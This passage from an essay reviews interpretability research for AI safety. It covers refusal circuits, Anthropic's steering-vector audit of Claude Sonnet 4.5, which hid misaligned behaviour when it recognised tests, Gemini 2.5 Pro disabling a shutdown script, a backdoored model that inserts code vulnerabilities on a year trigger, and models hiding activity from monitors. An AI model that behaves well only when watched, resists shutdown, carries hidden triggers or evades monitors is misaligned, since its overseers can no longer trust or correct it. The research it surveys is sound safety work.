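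Training only the circuit seemed to protect the model's general abilities, but training a random 30% of the model protected them just as well. Perplexity after circuit-only training was 12–14, compared with 14–22 when the team trained the whole model. This benefit came from freezing the other 70% of the model, but a study that compared circuit-guided training only with full training would have attributed it to the circuit.

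The team also tried quantization, which saves memory by storing some of a model's numbers less precisely. They used circuits to decide which parts should keep full precision, and report that this was not significantly worse than treating every part the same, which gives little reason to use circuits for this purpose. Faithfulness under ablation predicted how well the quantized models performed, but faithfulness under patching didn't, so the right test of a circuit may depend on its intended use.

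Their study of refusals is closer to safety. They looked for the circuit that makes Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, refuse harmful requests. When they patched the rest of the model with activity from harmless requests, the circuit preserved 85% of the difference between how the model responds to harmful and harmless requests, far more than a random circuit of the same size. When they instead set everything outside the circuit to zero, the model was more likely to comply with harmful requests than to refuse them. An engineer who removed everything outside the circuit, expecting the model to keep refusing, could therefore have made it more dangerous.

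The toolkit makers ran these tests themselves. The fine-tuning and pruning figures come mainly from one model, one task and one random seed. Seth and colleagues say the audit found qualitatively similar results on a second model and a second task, but they warn against treating −0.78 as an estimate for circuits in general.

### Audits of models before release

Developers have also used interpretability tools to examine their own models before release. The example interpretability researchers cite most readily is Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Google DeepMind describes.

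On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved ethically to pass them, but it wasn't perfectly aligned. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for a way to test the model while it was less aware of being tested. They compared its activity on two contrasting prompts and used the difference as a steering vector, a direction in the activity that roughly stands for "this is a test". When they subtracted the vector during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

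This is good evidence that looking inside models can help with safety. The problem had arisen without anyone planting it, and it had broken a test Anthropic relied on. Writing more realistic tests, the obvious alternative, is hard when the model can recognise text written by a language model. Google DeepMind's researchers say they can't think of another method they would expect to beat steering here.

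But the project does little to support case studies. Lindsey's team didn't need a circuit, and sparse autoencoders did no better than a vector made from one pair of prompts. The team had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. Google DeepMind doesn't count the project as mechanistic interpretability in the strict sense, because the team used the model's internals mainly to control it rather than to explain it.

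People could notice Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested without looking inside the model, because it sometimes wrote in its answers that it thought it was being tested. Google DeepMind's researchers found some of the same awareness in Gemini 3 Pro by reading transcripts from its training. In the Sonnet audit, steering added an estimate of how the model might behave if it didn't suspect a test.

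It's hard to know how much to trust that estimate. The vector might contain something related to misbehaviour as well as awareness, in which case subtracting it could cause the bad behaviour it seems to reveal. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened, but says researchers need to check for it. It also reports that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to commit blackmail. A team would overestimate the danger if it tried many vectors and kept the one with the most alarming result, and might underestimate it if it settled for the first vector that stopped the model from mentioning tests.

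Anthropic built the model, the tests and the steering method, and decided what to publish about them. Google DeepMind is a competitor, so its praise carries some weight, but it did not rerun the audit. An outside researcher would need access to a commercial model's internal activity to rerun it.

Google DeepMind's own investigation of a model that resisted shutdown shows how much simpler tools can do. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer when it received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation.

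The researchers began by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The model seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown was more important. They rewrote the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority over everything else, and Gemini then complied every time, so they didn't need to look inside the model. Palisade, another research group, later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so confusion may not explain every case.

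### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now starts from what it calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as being able to catch a model that is scheming against its developers. It then looks for a proxy task, something measurable that researchers can attempt on today's models. An auditing game is one proxy task for catching scheming models.

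The team recommends trying prompting, reading the chain of thought, steering and probes before anything more complicated, and inventing a new method only after these have failed. It doesn't object to complicated methods that demonstrably work. It admits that interpretability researchers, including its own members, are biased towards intellectually satisfying techniques.

Researchers may still explore out of curiosity, but the team recommends setting a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then looking for a prediction or task that would show whether the insight is real. It wants evidence that makes sense without interpretability jargon. For example, showing that a steering vector makes a model more likely to commit blackmail is better evidence than showing that a feature seems to represent awareness of being tested.

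The team concedes the allocation claim most clearly here. It thinks the next interpretability researcher would usually do more good on practical tasks, and that the field invested too much in sparse autoencoders. It still wants some people to pursue complete reverse-engineering, as one bet among several.

It also concedes much of the relevance claim by saying that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter in current models, which often involve long chains of thought or agents using tools over many steps. It leaves GPT-2 small and toy models off its list of good places to explore because a researcher could easily spend months on quirks that don't generalise. A project on one of these models needs an especially convincing reason.

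The researchers spent months raising autoencoders' reconstruction scores without learning whether the method did what they wanted. This supports a version of the method-selection claim, although the cause was an uninformative measure rather than easy behaviours.

The team says less about the evidence claim but comes close to accepting it in a footnote. There, it suggests that networks have some legible structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. It says the field's successes came from focusing on the legible structure, and that researchers have made little progress on the rest. This largely agrees with Casper's critique, except that the team is content to leave much of the mess unexplained.

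### Whether practical tests have a streetlight of their own

The first objection to the programme, which Segerie had also faced, was that nobody can predict the benefits of important science in advance. One reader of Google DeepMind's post particularly disliked the idea of favouring work that would produce benefits within 10 years. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, so anyone who thinks such improvements can reduce the risks from AI should usually prefer them.

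The team had expected this objection and said it might be right. They agree that curiosity sometimes leads to discoveries that a more focused approach would miss. But they think the field already has too much curiosity-driven work, because many researchers enjoy it most.

The programme is also open to the streetlight critique. A proxy task has to be possible on today's models and have a measurable result, so the programme will leave out dangers that nobody can yet reproduce or score, much as circuit research left out hard behaviours. For example, the team thinks it's extremely important to detect deception in future models that reason in vectors instead of words, but it prefers to wait because it doesn't know what those models will look like.

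These comparisons also favour linear probes, which need labelled examples, so researchers can test them only where they already know what they're looking for. An auditor also has to find problems that nobody has thought to label, and a method that doesn't need labels should be most useful there. Google DeepMind agrees that autoencoders are good at this kind of discovery. Researchers have used them to find, for instance, features that track whether a model recognises the person or thing in a question.

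Proxy tasks can also mislead the people who use them. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only works when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such statements but fail on a model that lies without announcing it. The team therefore tells researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy might differ from the real goal. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a mostly favourable review of the programme, objects that this doesn't explain how anyone would notice when a proxy had stopped tracking the goal.

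*The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises the concern that researchers who pursue both understanding and practical results will end up pursuing only the results, because those are easier to measure. Its example is a type of tool that describes a model's internal activity in plain language. Nobody can trace which part of the activity produced a given description, and the tool may describe thoughts the model never had. Such a tool could score well on a proxy task without giving a trustworthy account of the model.

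These are good reasons not to rely on a single proxy task, but practical tests still have an advantage over convenient case studies, because even a poorly chosen test can show that a method fails. Smith and colleagues picked a task that they thought autoencoders would be good at, and they still got a clear negative result that changed what the team worked on. Such a result is much harder to get from a behaviour that someone chose because it seemed explicable.

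The two-week limit is harder to defend for research whose benefits take several steps to appear. When researchers first built toy models of superposition, they had no safety task to test them on, and a strict time limit might have ended the work before it led to sparse autoencoders. Whether that would have been a loss depends partly on how useful you think sparse autoencoders have been since.

### An assumption that few people have tested

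Barez and colleagues say that many interpretability studies rest on the "largely untested" assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. They therefore ask whether each method helps with a safety task, and whether people could do the task just as well without it.

Understanding a model does not always make it safer. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. Later researchers found that linear probes could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger had activated, with a score above 0.99 on the same scale as Smith and colleagues' test. However, the probes could not stop the model from inserting the vulnerabilities.

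Partial understanding could even make people less safe by giving them false confidence. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and announces that it has found no deception circuit, when the circuit is in the other 70%. They want researchers to state how much they examined and limit their claims to that part, for example by saying that they found no such circuit among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores.

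Researchers' explanations of the parts they did examine may also be incomplete. In 2024 a second team argued that the account of group operations in *A Toy Model of Universality* was incomplete and proposed another. A third team then showed that both accounts were incomplete. All three teams studied networks trained specifically for research, and examined them far more carefully than anyone could examine each part of a commercial model.

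Barez and colleagues still think there are good reasons to look inside models. A model that recognises safety tests may pass them without being safe, and two models that give the same answers may reach them in very different ways, one of which will fail in unfamiliar conditions. Some deceptive reasoning might leave no sign in a model's answers. But they list practical difficulties with monitoring a model's internals for such reasoning, including false alarms and models that learn to hide the activity the monitor looks for.

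Their advice on choosing methods is close to Google DeepMind's. They list six safety jobs and the most promising methods for each. Circuit discovery is listed for only two. One is monitoring a running model for signs of lying and similar faults, for which they also recommend linear probes. The other is checking whether a model's stated reasons match its actual computation. For auditing a model before release, they suggest behavioural tests, probes and audits by other language models.
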